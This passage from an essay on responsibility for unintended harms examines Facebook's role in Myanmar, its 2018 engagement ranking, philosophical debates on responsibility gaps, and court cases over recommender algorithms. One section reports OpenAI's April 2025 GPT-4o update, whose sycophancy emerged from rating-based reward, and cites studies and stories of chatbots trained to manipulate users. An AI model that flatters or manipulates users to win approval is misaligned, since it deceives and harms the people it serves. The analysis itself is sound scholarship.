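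| May 2015 | David Madden, who founded a technology centre in Myanmar, tells staff that Facebook could play the part that radio played in Rwanda. |
| January 2017 | Madden repeats the comparison and tells the company that its methods of finding and removing dangerous posts don't work. |
| June 2017 | Rio asks a visiting delegation for a better way to report emergencies. They tell her that ordinary reports take about six hours. In a test that she and her colleagues then run, most take more than 48. |
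| August 2017 | The army's campaign begins. |
| 2018 | Facebook bans Min Aung Hlaing and other officers, and says that it had not done enough to prevent misuse of its platform. |

In mid-2014, Facebook had one Burmese-speaking moderator, who worked in Dublin. By one account, it had five in April 2018, for 18 million users. The UN mission reported a post that called a human rights defender a traitor and had comments calling for his death. It reported the post four times, and each time Facebook replied that the post did not break its rules.

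The Intercept's *Facebook brushed off the UN five separate times over calls for murder* (2018) contrasts Facebook's response to warnings with Mark Zuckerberg's remark to the New Yorker that the company needed to move away from "a reactive model". The word "reactive" overstates what Facebook did, since for years it had hardly reacted to explicit warnings.

Most of this evidence comes from the people who gave the warnings. Amnesty asked Meta (called Facebook until 2021) what it had done before 2017 to keep its algorithms from amplifying hatred of the Rohingya. Meta replied that it had since invested significantly in Myanmar but could not discuss the earlier period because of lawsuits.

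The warnings were also mainly about hateful posts and Facebook's failure to remove them. Madden told Amnesty that he and his colleagues had pointed out how quickly dangerous posts spread, but had not put their concerns in terms of algorithms. According to an internal Facebook presentation from 2016, the company's recommendation tools accounted for 64% of the times people joined extremist groups. That research covered large political groups in Germany, not Myanmar, but it gave the company a reason to worry about recommendations elsewhere.

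The army's propagandists acted with purpose. Facebook's managers were probably reckless, since staff had heard that their platform might contribute to mass killing and left almost nobody to moderate it. Sidoti goes further and calls the company's conduct "wilful blindness", meaning that it avoided finding out what it had reason to suspect. Facebook may have been only negligent about ranking, because there is little evidence that anyone there had considered what the algorithm was doing in Myanmar.

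The case fits badly into TASRA, whose decision tree sorts harms by the intentions of the people who *created* the technology. Facebook's creators did not intend the harm, so the case counts as wilful indifference if managers believed the warnings, and as "worse than expected" if they didn't. Neither type accounts for the army's use of Facebook to prepare for ethnic cleansing, which resembles state weaponisation.

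Some people planned the harm in Myanmar, and someone at Facebook had thought of it, but as far as anyone has shown, nobody at Facebook wanted it.

### The ranking change of 2018

In January 2018, Zuckerberg announced that the main goal of Facebook's feed would change from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "meaningful social interactions". The change came too late to have affected the violence of 2017. It is a better test of whether an unplanned harm stays unplanned once people know about it, because no army or movement was behind it and the Facebook Papers record some of what staff said afterwards.

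Zuckerberg's public reason was that people benefit more from interacting with friends and family than from passively watching videos. He said he expected them to spend less time on Facebook as a result. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz reported a further reason in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on the leaked documents. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen during 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. Both reasons may have been sincere, and neither involves wanting to make anyone angry.

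Hagey and Horwitz also published the main point values.

| Response to a post | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Significant comment, or reshare with added text | 30 |

A holiday photo with 100 likes scores 100 points, while a post that provokes long, furious comments from four people scores 120, before the adjustment for how close the people were to each other.

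The ranking also favoured posts likely to get comments and reshares from people further down a chain of sharing. In a December 2019 memo quoted by Amnesty International, an employee explained that the system separately predicted what a user would engage with and what they might pass on for others to engage with.

### Warnings and fixes

Some people at the company saw the risk before the change. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in the Washington Post's *Five Points for Anger, One for a "Like"* (2021) that the company began giving emoji reactions extra weight in 2017. One employee had asked whether favouring controversial posts, including those that made people angry, might encourage spam and abuse. A colleague replied that it was possible.

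Outsiders noticed the effects within months. In the autumn of 2018, Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook that divisive posts were doing unusually well under the new system. In 2019, its researchers reported that political parties in Europe had complained that they had to post more negative material to reach people. If the parties were right, the ranking was changing what politicians wrote, an effect that trials comparing two feeds would not detect.

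By August 2019, an employee had written, in a comment quoted by Amnesty, that there was "compelling evidence" that the product played a part in spreading hate speech and misinformation. The employee pointed to virality, recommendations and "optimizing for engagement". The December 2019 memo reported that, in experiments, removing the predictions about reshares had improved results on the company's measures of misinformation and hate. It also noted that when someone commented that they hated a post, this could cause the system to show the post to more people.

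A July 2019 document is especially important evidence of what Facebook knew. Its writer explained that staff could estimate whether a ranking change was likely to increase hate speech or misinformation, but couldn't reliably find the individual posts and push them down. By the best estimates the writer had seen, Facebook took action against only about 2% of the hate speech on its platform. The writer added that "policy concerns" often ruled out technically possible changes.

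These documents are limited evidence. Individual employees wrote them, and some of the most quotable lines are comments on somebody else's post. Such lines show what one person believed, and perhaps what that person's readers knew, but not what the people in charge believed. Haugen also chose which documents to copy, and because she wanted to expose the company's failings, her collection may under-represent arguments in its defence.

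Hagey and Horwitz describe one decision that did reach Zuckerberg. In the spring of 2020, Facebook stopped boosting posts about politics and health that were likely to set off chains of resharing, after tests showed that the change reduced false content. In April, Anna Stepanov, who led work on these problems, briefed Zuckerberg on extending the change to other kinds of post. She told colleagues that he was open to testing it, but that the company would not launch it if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions, the metric it had introduced in 2018.

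The company was more willing to change the weight of the angry reaction. According to Merrill and Oremus, it cut the weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists found that people then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and used Facebook as much as before. So at least one harmful setting had stayed in place for about three years, although the company lost almost nothing by removing it.

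Meta told the Journal that its ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions had been growing since long before Facebook existed. Both claims are true, but a company can worsen a division it did not start. In another statement from September 2021, the company said it had previously not dealt with safety problems early enough when developing products, but had since "fundamentally changed" its approach. Amnesty later asked when Meta had first learned of the risks from its ranking algorithms, and Meta did not answer.

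### When a known side effect becomes a means

The degree of fault in this case rises over time. In January 2018 it was perhaps negligence, or mild recklessness if the people who approved the change had heard the concerns about angry posts. After the experiments of 2019, the managers who read the results knew that some settings put more hateful and false posts into people's feeds. Under Ashton's definition of oblique intent, they intended that result if they kept the settings while almost certain of the effect. But they could not have known with similar certainty that those posts damaged whole societies, because that question, raised by the third premise, is still unsettled.

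TASRA has the same difficulty with time, since the change started out as "worse than expected" and became "wilful indifference" as the evidence came in. Critch and Russell's own story for wilful indifference is close to what happened. In it, a company called X-corp uses A/B tests to gain users, and the tests favour versions that cause users to make problems for one another. Employees worry, but it never seems a convenient time to change a profitable strategy. Critch and Russell published the story two years after the Facebook Papers, so the resemblance is not evidence that they predicted what happened.

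Knowing about a harm is still not the same as planning it. By the counterfactual test, the hatred was a side effect, because Zuckerberg would presumably have wanted to protect the metric even if hateful posts were going to spread just as widely whatever the company did.

This answer depends on where the extra comments came from, though. If most came from people discussing their friends' news and a few from people shouting at each other about politics, a manager who keeps the formula wants the first kind and tolerates the second. If the proportions were reversed and the manager has seen the figures, a manager who keeps the formula for the sake of those comments is using anger as a means of getting them. The published documents seem to show managers tolerating anger, and none that reporters have described shows a manager choosing it, but nobody outside the company knows the proportions.

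In 2018, probably nobody at Facebook planned to make people angrier. By 2020, that was true only in the sense that nobody there seems to have wanted the anger for its own sake.

The episode also bears on where to draw the boundary of an agent. The earlier test was whether engineers would reject a winning version after learning that it had harmed users. At Facebook they sometimes did. But a rule against launching any fix that materially reduces the metric comes close to the short script that could have replaced them, because it lets human judgement prevail only when the fix would reduce the metric little or not at all.

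### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the language model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people to a degree that many found absurd. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, but OpenAI said the updated model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions.

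OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score each response for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

In an invented example, a user proposes a bad business idea, and the model can either point out the flaw or praise the idea.

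| Response | Main signal | User rating | Total if ratings count for 10% | Total if ratings count for 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Points out the flaw | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Praises the idea | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

Praise gets the higher score once user ratings count for more than a third of the total. The people who set the weight may have been thinking only about making better use of feedback. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

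The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes may have made the model sycophantic only in combination. The case therefore resembles an invisible-hand process within one company, in which separate teams each improved their own part and nobody chose the overall result.

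OpenAI had only weak warnings before the launch. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's launch process included no test for sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time and the company's published guidelines discouraged it. Managers gave the good test results more weight than the testers' unease and launched the model.

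OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong, and late that night staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's user forum, quotes the company's first public account, in which it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good.

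In 2023, Critch and Russell warned that a system trained only on user feedback might learn to trick people into thinking it more helpful than it is. In experiments published in 2024, Williams and Carroll produced manipulative chatbots by training them on simulated ratings of a similar kind. A company that knew of this risk, added such a signal and had no test for this effect was negligent. Whether it was also reckless depends on how its managers interpreted the testers' comments, and the only detailed official account is the company's own.

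Under TASRA's categories, the update could count as either "bigger than expected" or "worse than expected". OpenAI didn't announce it because it thought the update would be fairly subtle, which suggests "bigger than expected", though it certainly expected ChatGPT as a whole to have a major effect on society. The update also closely resembles one of Critch and Russell's stories for "worse than expected", in which an email assistant learns from users' approval that making them anxious about their friends gets more of its suggestions accepted. In the story it takes years for everyone to notice, whereas OpenAI noticed within three days.

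That speed is the clearest difference from Facebook, but it may not mean that OpenAI's managers were more scrupulous. Users were publicly mocking the chatbot, and OpenAI had an earlier version ready to restore, whereas Facebook's staff had to argue from statistics about effects that no single user could see. Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in the New York Times in November 2025 that people who tested the flattering model were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. OpenAI would have faced a harder decision if the model had had the same effect on return visits but had flattered users too subtly to be mocked.

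Of the three cases, this one best fits the description "no human plan". Nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted the flattery, as an end or a means, or to have known before the launch how bad it would be.

The GPT‑4o update is also the weakest example of societal harm. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, so even a rare effect could have reached many people. If one in 100,000 had made a disastrous decision because of the update, that would be 5,000 people. But this rate is invented, and the update was fully live for only a few days. Nobody has published a count of the people it harmed, and there is no evidence that it damaged a shared institution.

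## Who is responsible when nobody meant the harm

If nobody at OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to flatter its users, it may seem that nobody deserves blame for any harm the flattery did. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm and no person seems to meet the conditions for blame. The term comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which presents the gap as a new problem that learning machines create.

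### Matthias's argument

Matthias begins with ordinary machines, where responsibility depends on control. A manufacturer specifies what a machine will do, and an owner who uses it as specified accepts responsibility for the results. If someone burns down their house with a candle, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Occasionally nobody is responsible. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, with signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Most people would call this an accident, and society would bear the cost.

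He argues that with machines that learn, many more harms become cases of this kind. In one of his examples, the lifts in an office tower adapt to the building's traffic and one day leave an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so she misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer supplied a sound learning method, but the lifts have since changed their own settings in response to the people who use them. The manufacturer also could not have removed every error in advance, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some.

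The full argument has three premises:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict or control its behaviour well enough to meet this condition.
3. The machine cannot take the blame instead.

If all three are true, some harms are nobody's responsibility. Matthias defends only the first two. The philosopher Robert Sparrow supplied the third in a 2007 article about autonomous weapons. As Nyholm (2017) reports in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Sparrow thought it pointless to hold a robot responsible because it cannot suffer from punishment.

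### Applying the argument to a recommender

The second premise is weak for a recommender because its maker chooses the objective, watches the results and can switch the system off. The company cannot predict which post a particular user will see, but societal harm does not depend on one post. Suppose a platform shows people ten billion posts a day, and a new formula raises the share that incite hatred from 1.0% to 1.2%. No engineer could identify the extra twenty million posts in advance, but a good A/B test could reveal the increase before the launch. Facebook's staff were in roughly this position with hate speech in 2019.

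Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge in a footnote, writing that knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors. That is a fair point about the executive, who suffered from a single error, but it doesn't apply to harms that are themselves statistical.

The company's control has limits. In the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, switching the ranking off did not reverse the effects of switching it on, and engineers cannot make politicians unlearn the habit of writing angrier posts. But a company that knows it may be unable to undo an effect has a reason to test more carefully before launching. Nyholm similarly argues that people who choose to use equipment they know is dangerous and runs on a randomising program can hardly plead that they didn't know what it would do.

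Matthias's first premise is too strict because it requires that people know the particular facts of their action, which would excuse the man who lit his bonfire without looking over the fence. *Find the Gap* (2024) argues that gaps in knowledge and control are so common that, if they were enough to remove responsibility, we could make no sense of holding anyone responsible. A better premise would also cover facts that people *should* have known. Then a recommender's maker would escape blame only for harms that reasonable care would not have revealed.

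Some harms may be nobody's fault. Two companies could each test a pricing program thoroughly and find nothing wrong, because prices rise only when the two programs interact. The same may be true of the earliest harms from a new kind of product. But people become responsible as evidence of the harm comes in. Facebook's first engineers could hardly have foreseen its role in Myanmar, but by 2015 staff at its headquarters had heard that it might contribute to a genocide.

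*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (2024) challenges the third premise by separating senses of blame. Punishing a machine may be pointless, but its conduct might still reflect badly on it if it shows what the machine cares about. A ranking formula is a poor candidate even for this kind of blame, because people at the company programmed in the only thing it "cares" about. Blaming the machine would not clear its makers either, just as a bank robber is no less guilty for having had a partner.

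### Denying the gap, or accepting it

Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. John Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), summarises Tigard's reasoning as a dilemma. If we can trace the harm to people, they are responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine can't properly be blamed either, then nobody ought to be blamed, so there is still no gap. This is convincing about blame, since harm can occur without anyone being at fault, as in an earthquake. It is less convincing about the victims' losses, which somebody still has to bear.

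Kiener (2025) thinks that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, because many people are responsible for the same harm. That fits Myanmar better than a responsibility gap, in which nobody is responsible. The army's propagandists, the owners of clickbait sites and Facebook's managers all contributed, and none of them is excused by what the others did. In practice, though, having too many responsible people can be as much of a problem as having none, because each of them will try to blame the others.

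Part of the disagreement is about what responsibility is. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (Oimann and Tollon, 2025) traces it to an older dispute over the importance of resentment, gratitude and similar reactions. Someone who thinks that being responsible means being a proper target of resentment will find a ranking formula an unsatisfying target and may conclude that there is a responsibility gap. Someone who thinks it means owing others an explanation will look for people who can give one, and a platform company usually has such people. Tigard favours something like the second approach in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (2021), treating demands for answers as a way to find out who is responsible.

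Nyholm accepts that some machines are agents but denies that they act alone. He compares them to a child who robs a bank with an adult. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, but we hold the adult responsible for starting and supervising the robbery. To find the people in charge of a machine, he would ask who supervises it, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who can best observe what it does, and who understands at least roughly how it works. For a recommender, the answer to all five is mostly the company, though users can close the app and partly influence what they see.

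"Collaboration" is a little odd as a description of this, because a ranking model has no awareness of working with anyone. But Nyholm's questions would be just as useful for finding who was in charge of a simple tool. They are less useful for finding who within a company was in charge, and he leaves open how to divide responsibility among several people. He also concedes that real gaps in responsibility could appear if people lost control of advanced robots and could no longer stop or update them.

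Danaher accepts that there are responsibility gaps and argues that we should sometimes welcome them. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and any decision leaves one unmet. A doctor who can save only one of two patients may feel guilty whichever she saves, and other people may blame her unfairly. Leaving the choice to a machine, which feels no distress, would spare her some of hers.

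Some decisions on a platform may be tragic choices, such as whether to remove a video that documents a massacre but might provoke revenge. Ranking posts by engagement mostly doesn't involve such choices. When Facebook's managers weighed less hate against fewer comments, they were weighing an obligation against the company's interests. Danaher also wants people to discuss openly whether a decision really involves a tragic choice before they hand it over.

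### Blame, payment and repair

Matthias deliberately treats moral responsibility and legal liability together. If we separate them, we can find much of the responsibility that seemed to be missing. Suppose a company tests a ranking change with great care and launches it, and two years later researchers show that the change led to attacks on a minority in a way that no reasonable test would have detected.

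| | What it usually depends on | In this case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blame | Fault, which means at least negligence | Nobody deserves it. |
| Liability to pay | A rule about who bears the loss, with or without fault | The company could reasonably have to pay, because it profited from the risk and can insure against it. |
| Duty to repair or prevent | A connection to the harm and the ability to do something about it | The company must change the ranking and help to undo the damage. |

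The duty in the last row starts when the company learns of the harm. A company that ignores this duty becomes blameworthy, even though the original harm was an accident. Much of the case against Facebook's 2018 ranking change is an argument of this kind.

Paying for harm without blaming anyone is a familiar idea. Nyholm describes a proposal by Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin to cover crashes by automated cars through a tax or compulsory insurance for all users, since they all create much the same risk. Danaher suggests social insurance funds for harm that results from delegating decisions to machines. Elsewhere he has warned of a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish somebody but no one is a suitable target. An insurance payment may not satisfy them.

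A fund would also work less well for recommenders than for cars. It could pay for a burnt shop if someone could show that the ranking had contributed to the fire, but no payment could restore trust in an election. And if every platform paid the same amount per user, a careless company would have no financial reason to improve.

### Structural injustice

The philosopher Iris Marion Young developed an account of responsibility for harms that have no culprit. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she imagines Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. The flats Sandy can afford are far from her job, so she spends her savings on a car. When she finds a flat, the landlord wants a deposit of three months' rent. She no longer has the money, and she and her children face homelessness. Everyone she dealt with acted legally, and most were kind to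 her.

Young uses the term structural injustice for cases where people who follow accepted rules for ordinary reasons together put whole groups at risk. Under her social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to the process shares a responsibility to change it. They don't deserve blame for taking part. Their responsibility concerns the future, and they can fulfil it only by acting together. How much each person should do depends on their power over the process, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it, and their ability to organise with others.

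The model suits the long-term effects of ranking, if those effects are real. Politicians and journalists who write for reach, readers who reply in anger, and engineers who keep the version with more replies might each be behaving reasonably. It suits Myanmar less well, because the army planned its campaign and Facebook's managers ignored explicit warnings. Young would not object to blaming the army and the managers, since she meant her model to supplement ordinary blame.

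In her foreword to Young's book, Martha Nussbaum objects that if people fail to do their share this year, then by next year the failure is in the past, and Young's model seems to rule out blaming them for it. They could therefore put off acting forever without being at fault. Nussbaum's objection seems right, and the obvious remedy is to allow blame for neglecting the duty, though not for having taken part in the process.

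### The company as the culprit

When one organisation runs the whole process, a simpler answer is that the organisation is responsible. A platform company counts as an agent on List and Pettit's account, and they argue that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice that matters morally, can understand what is at stake, and has enough control to choose. Facebook arguably met these conditions by 2019, when it had experiments showing the effects of its predictions about reshares and could remove those predictions.

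List and Pettit give the example of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found carelessness throughout the company, but no individual's fault seemed large enough to match the disaster. List and Pettit argue that if only individuals can be responsible, part of the responsibility falls on nobody, and people have an incentive to organise their business to achieve this. In the earlier example of three managers voting on a ranking formula, it likewise makes more sense to criticise the company, whose procedure led to the launch, than any one manager.

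Fining a company penalises its shareholders and perhaps staff who had no part in the decision, and a rich company may treat the fine as a business expense. Blaming the company could also protect a manager who deserves blame personally, although List and Pettit allow that both may be responsible.

Applied to a recommender, the two accounts would ask for different things.

| | Social connection model | Company as responsible agent |
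| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineers | Press for better objectives, together with engineers at other companies | Report what tests show, and answer for their own part |
| Managers | Do more than others because they have more power, and agree changes with rivals so that no company loses by going first | Make sure the company can notice harm and act on it, and explain its decisions publicly |
| Advertisers | Demand changes jointly, since one advertiser has little influence | Answer only for advertising or pressure that contributed to the harm |
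| Users | Think about what they share, and join others in asking for changes | Demand an explanation, and answer for what they post |

Young's demands on advertisers are harder to meet than they look. In July 2020, more than a thousand advertisers left Facebook in protest at hate speech, but the company had millions of others and its revenue kept growing. Young would ask more of managers because they can do much more. But a company is easier to hold to its duties than a crowd, so where one company controls the system's objective, the corporate account should probably come first.

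### Agency laundering

Some critics object on practical grounds to calling an algorithm an agent, because doing so helps the people behind the algorithm avoid blame. Rubel, Castro and Pham make this objection precise in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019). They imagine the head of a university department who wants to abolish a subject. She could do so herself, but she appoints a committee that she knows will do it, and then tells her angry colleagues that the committee decided.

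By their definition, people launder their agency if they:

- are morally responsible for some matter;
- make sure that another person, process or machine plays a causal part in it;
- present that other party as having morally relevant qualities, such as being neutral or reliable;
- thereby obscure how much they caused themselves; and
- as a result, fail to account properly for what happened.

The last condition separates laundering from honest delegation. If a department head appoints the same committee because she believes in shared decisions, she only has to explain why she appointed it, even if she could predict the result.

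Rubel and colleagues' main example is Facebook's advertising system. In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica found that it could aim advertisements at about 2,200 users in a category called "Jew hater". The software rated this audience too small and suggested adding other categories. Facebook explained that algorithms had created the categories from what users wrote in their profiles, and its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, wrote that the company "never intended or anticipated this functionality being used this way". Rubel and colleagues accept this, but they think Facebook also needed to explain why it had built a system that sold such categories with so little human supervision, which would have cost money.

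One step in their analysis is weak. They say Facebook implied that the categories were relevant and appropriate by offering them for sale. A shop that sells a kitchen knife implies that the knife cuts, but not that every use of it is acceptable. The charge doesn't depend heavily on this step, though, because Facebook directed attention to the algorithms in its own explanation.

Rubel and colleagues also argue that claiming a responsibility gap can be a form of laundering. Suppose a company sells a learning toy without checking whether it might knock over a toddler, and after an accident says that nobody can predict what machine learning will do. The company is explaining the toy's last movement when it should be explaining why it sold the toy untested. Danaher replies that nobody should be blamed for a truly tragic choice, so there is nothing of equal value to launder. He agrees that people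 will falsely claim to have faced tragic choices.

Harari writes that Facebook's algorithms decided to spread hatred. He isn't avoiding responsibility by saying so, because he was not responsible for the algorithms, and he wants Facebook to bear *more* blame. A company could borrow his wording to avoid blame, but companies can also do that without calling anything an agent. In its statement on Myanmar, Facebook described its platform as something that other people had misused. When Uber's drivers complained that the higher fares its app had predicted did not appear, the company could point to the market. "We are not setting the price," its chief executive Travis Kalanick said of such fares, although Uber had designed the pricing and its prompts brought in the extra drivers who helped bring fares down.

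### The owner of a dangerous animal

Calling a system an agent can also increase what we expect of its maker. Someone who keeps a tiger has to take more care than someone who keeps a statue of one, because the tiger will look for a way out. Danaher mentions earlier work that modelled responsibility for machines on people's responsibility for trained animals. If a dog bites a child, nobody thinks the dog's agency excuses its owner, and an owner who already knew it bit people is more to blame.

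If a recommender is a passive tool, it may be enough for an engineer to confirm that it follows its instructions. If it searches for whatever raises its score, the engineer should also ask what unintended behaviour would raise it. An engineer can foresee that a system that can raise its score by changing its users might find a way to do so, even without predicting the exact method that Kasirzadeh and Evans's system learned. A company that describes its software as an agent therefore has less excuse for failing to anticipate this kind of behaviour.

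A platform company should arguably face a stricter duty than a tiger's owner, because the owner did not choose the tiger's instincts, while the company chose its system's objective. This makes the company more like someone who trains dogs to fight. It also has better means of control. Desai and Riedl (2026), a law professor and a computer scientist, argue that the means of disciplining AI agents may be stronger than those the law uses on human agents. A company can come close to simulating a month of its software's behaviour in advance and restoring the previous week's version, neither of which an employer can do with an employee.

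Comparing a recommender to a dog works only if people keep the owner in mind. When people hear that a dog has bitten someone, they ask whose dog it was. When they hear that "the algorithm decided", they are less likely to ask whose algorithm it was, partly because most people have never seen anyone set a ranking formula's weights. A writer who calls a recommender an agent can help readers remember the company by naming it and the system's objective in the same sentence, as in "Facebook trained a system to get comments and shares, and that system selected Wirathu's posts."

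## What the law requires: intent, knowledge or effect

Few of the laws that apply to recommender systems require proof that anyone planned the harm. Depending on the law, a claimant or regulator may have to show that a company knowingly helped a wrongdoer, that it was careless, that its product is harming the public, or only that it failed to look for risks and reduce them. The same ranking formula can therefore be lawful under one standard and unlawful under another.

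### Knowingly helping a wrongdoer

On New Year's Day 2017, a gunman acting for the Islamic State (ISIS) killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. Relatives of one victim sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under an American statute that lets victims sue anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". They said the platforms and their recommendation algorithms had helped ISIS recruit members and raise funds.

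The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). In a passage the Free Speech Center quotes, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the algorithms appeared "agnostic as to the nature of the content". They matched any content, including ISIS's, with whoever was likely to view it. Thomas regarded them as part of the platforms' infrastructure. He noted that nobody would normally accuse a phone company of abetting a drug deal because its conference calls made the sale easier.

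The companies' knowledge did not change the result. The law professor Eric Goldman points out in *The Internet Survives SCOTUS Review (This Time)* that the Court accepted the allegation that Twitter knew it was playing some sort of role in ISIS's activities. *The Twitter decision is about more than the internet*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, explains that general knowledge that terrorists may be using a service open to everyone is not enough to make a platform liable.

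This standard is demanding. The statute would not cover Myanmar's army, but a court applying the same test to Myanmar would probably want evidence that Facebook had helped with particular attacks. Staff had heard an alarming but general warning that the platform might contribute to a genocide.

The Court decided the case on the complaint alone, before anyone had produced evidence about how the algorithms worked, so "agnostic" describes only what the family had alleged. The word is also misleading if it suggests that a formula treats all content alike, since one that rewards comments favours posts that start arguments. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Are Social Media Algorithms “Passive Nonfeasance”?* criticises the Court for treating such systems as passive. Klenk would go further, since his account of manipulation treats this kind of indifference as the fault, whereas Thomas treated it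 as part of the defence.

The best argument for the demanding standard is that it protects free expression. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Supreme Court Rules in Two Major Social Media Cases* describes a brief filed by the institute and six other organisations, which argued that platforms would take down lawful speech to be safe if they could easily become liable for aiding and abetting. The ACLU gives an example of how this already goes wrong, in which a platform confuses a post about a landmark mosque with one about a terrorist group.

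### Whose speech a recommendation is

In a companion case, *Gonzalez v. Google*, the Court avoided deciding whether Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects a platform that recommends what its users post, a question that has since become central. Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, for example, the victim can sue the user but not Facebook.

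The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, took up the question in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). TikTok's For You feed had shown a ten-year-old girl, Nylah Anderson, a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves on camera. She tried it and died. Rasin (2024) reports that her mother sued for negligence and strict product liability, which can make a manufacturer liable for a defective product even if it was not careless, and that the trial court dismissed the case under Section 230.

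The Third Circuit (2024) revived the lawsuit, holding that Section 230 protects platforms from suits over other people's speech but not over their own, and that TikTok's selection of videos for its feed was its own expressive activity. Communications Daily's *Third Circuit Finds TikTok Could Be Liable for Algorithmic Feed* (2024) notes that the judges distinguished the feed from TikTok's search function. If Nylah had searched for the video herself, TikTok might have kept its protection.

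Harari compares Facebook's algorithms to newspaper editors. The court took a similar view of the feed, but identified TikTok as the editor. Because the judges treated the algorithm's selections as the company's own, they did not need to ask whether the algorithm was an agent.

*Anderson* doesn't directly contradict *Taamneh*. In *Taamneh* the Supreme Court decided what counts as culpable help, while in *Anderson* the appeals court decided only that a lawsuit against TikTok could go ahead. But the Supreme Court described a recommender as infrastructure indifferent to content, and the appeals court described it as editorial expression. Neither description fits an engagement formula very well. People at the company choose the formula's weights, so it is not simply infrastructure, but they can choose them without expressing any opinion about choking.

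The Third Circuit relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that platforms engage in their own expression when they compile other people's posts. But the Supreme Court said in a footnote that it was not addressing feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users behave online. If TikTok's feed mostly works that way, *Moody* supports the Third Circuit's decision less than that court claimed.

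In *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit*, Goldman objects to the outcome as well as the reasoning. He notes that the Blackout Challenge is older than TikTok and the internet, and says that holding the wrong party liable does not serve justice. McBrien's *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning* (2024) agrees that Section 230 should not block claims about TikTok's own design, but doubts the court's reasoning. The Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak?* describes a trade-off in the decision. The more a recommendation counts as the platform's own speech, the less Section 230 protects it, but the stronger the platform's claim to First Amendment protection.

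### Carelessness

A negligence claim requires less than a claim of knowing assistance. A claimant has to show that a company owed her a duty of care, that it did less than a reasonably careful company would have done, and that this failure caused her injury.

A Los Angeles jury applied this standard to Meta and Google in March 2026. The claimant, a 20-year-old woman identified in court papers as K.G.M., had used social media compulsively as a small child and blamed it for her depression and anxiety. Her lawyers challenged the design of Instagram and YouTube rather than particular posts, which helped the claim avoid Section 230. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) describes a second ground, that the companies had failed to warn of the risks of using their platforms.

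After almost seven weeks of trial and nine days of deliberation, the jury found both companies negligent. Good Morning America reports that the jury answered yes to every question about negligence and failure to warn, by ten votes to two. Daily Journal's *Punitive damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict* reports that the jury awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation and another $3 million as punishment. Meta has to pay 70% of the total, or $4.2 million, and Google $1.8 million.

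The punitive award required a finding of greater fault than negligence. In California, a jury can award punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice can include consciously disregarding other people's safety. So the jurors evidently thought the companies had been worse than careless. They gave no reasons, so it isn't clear from the verdict which documents or witnesses persuaded them.

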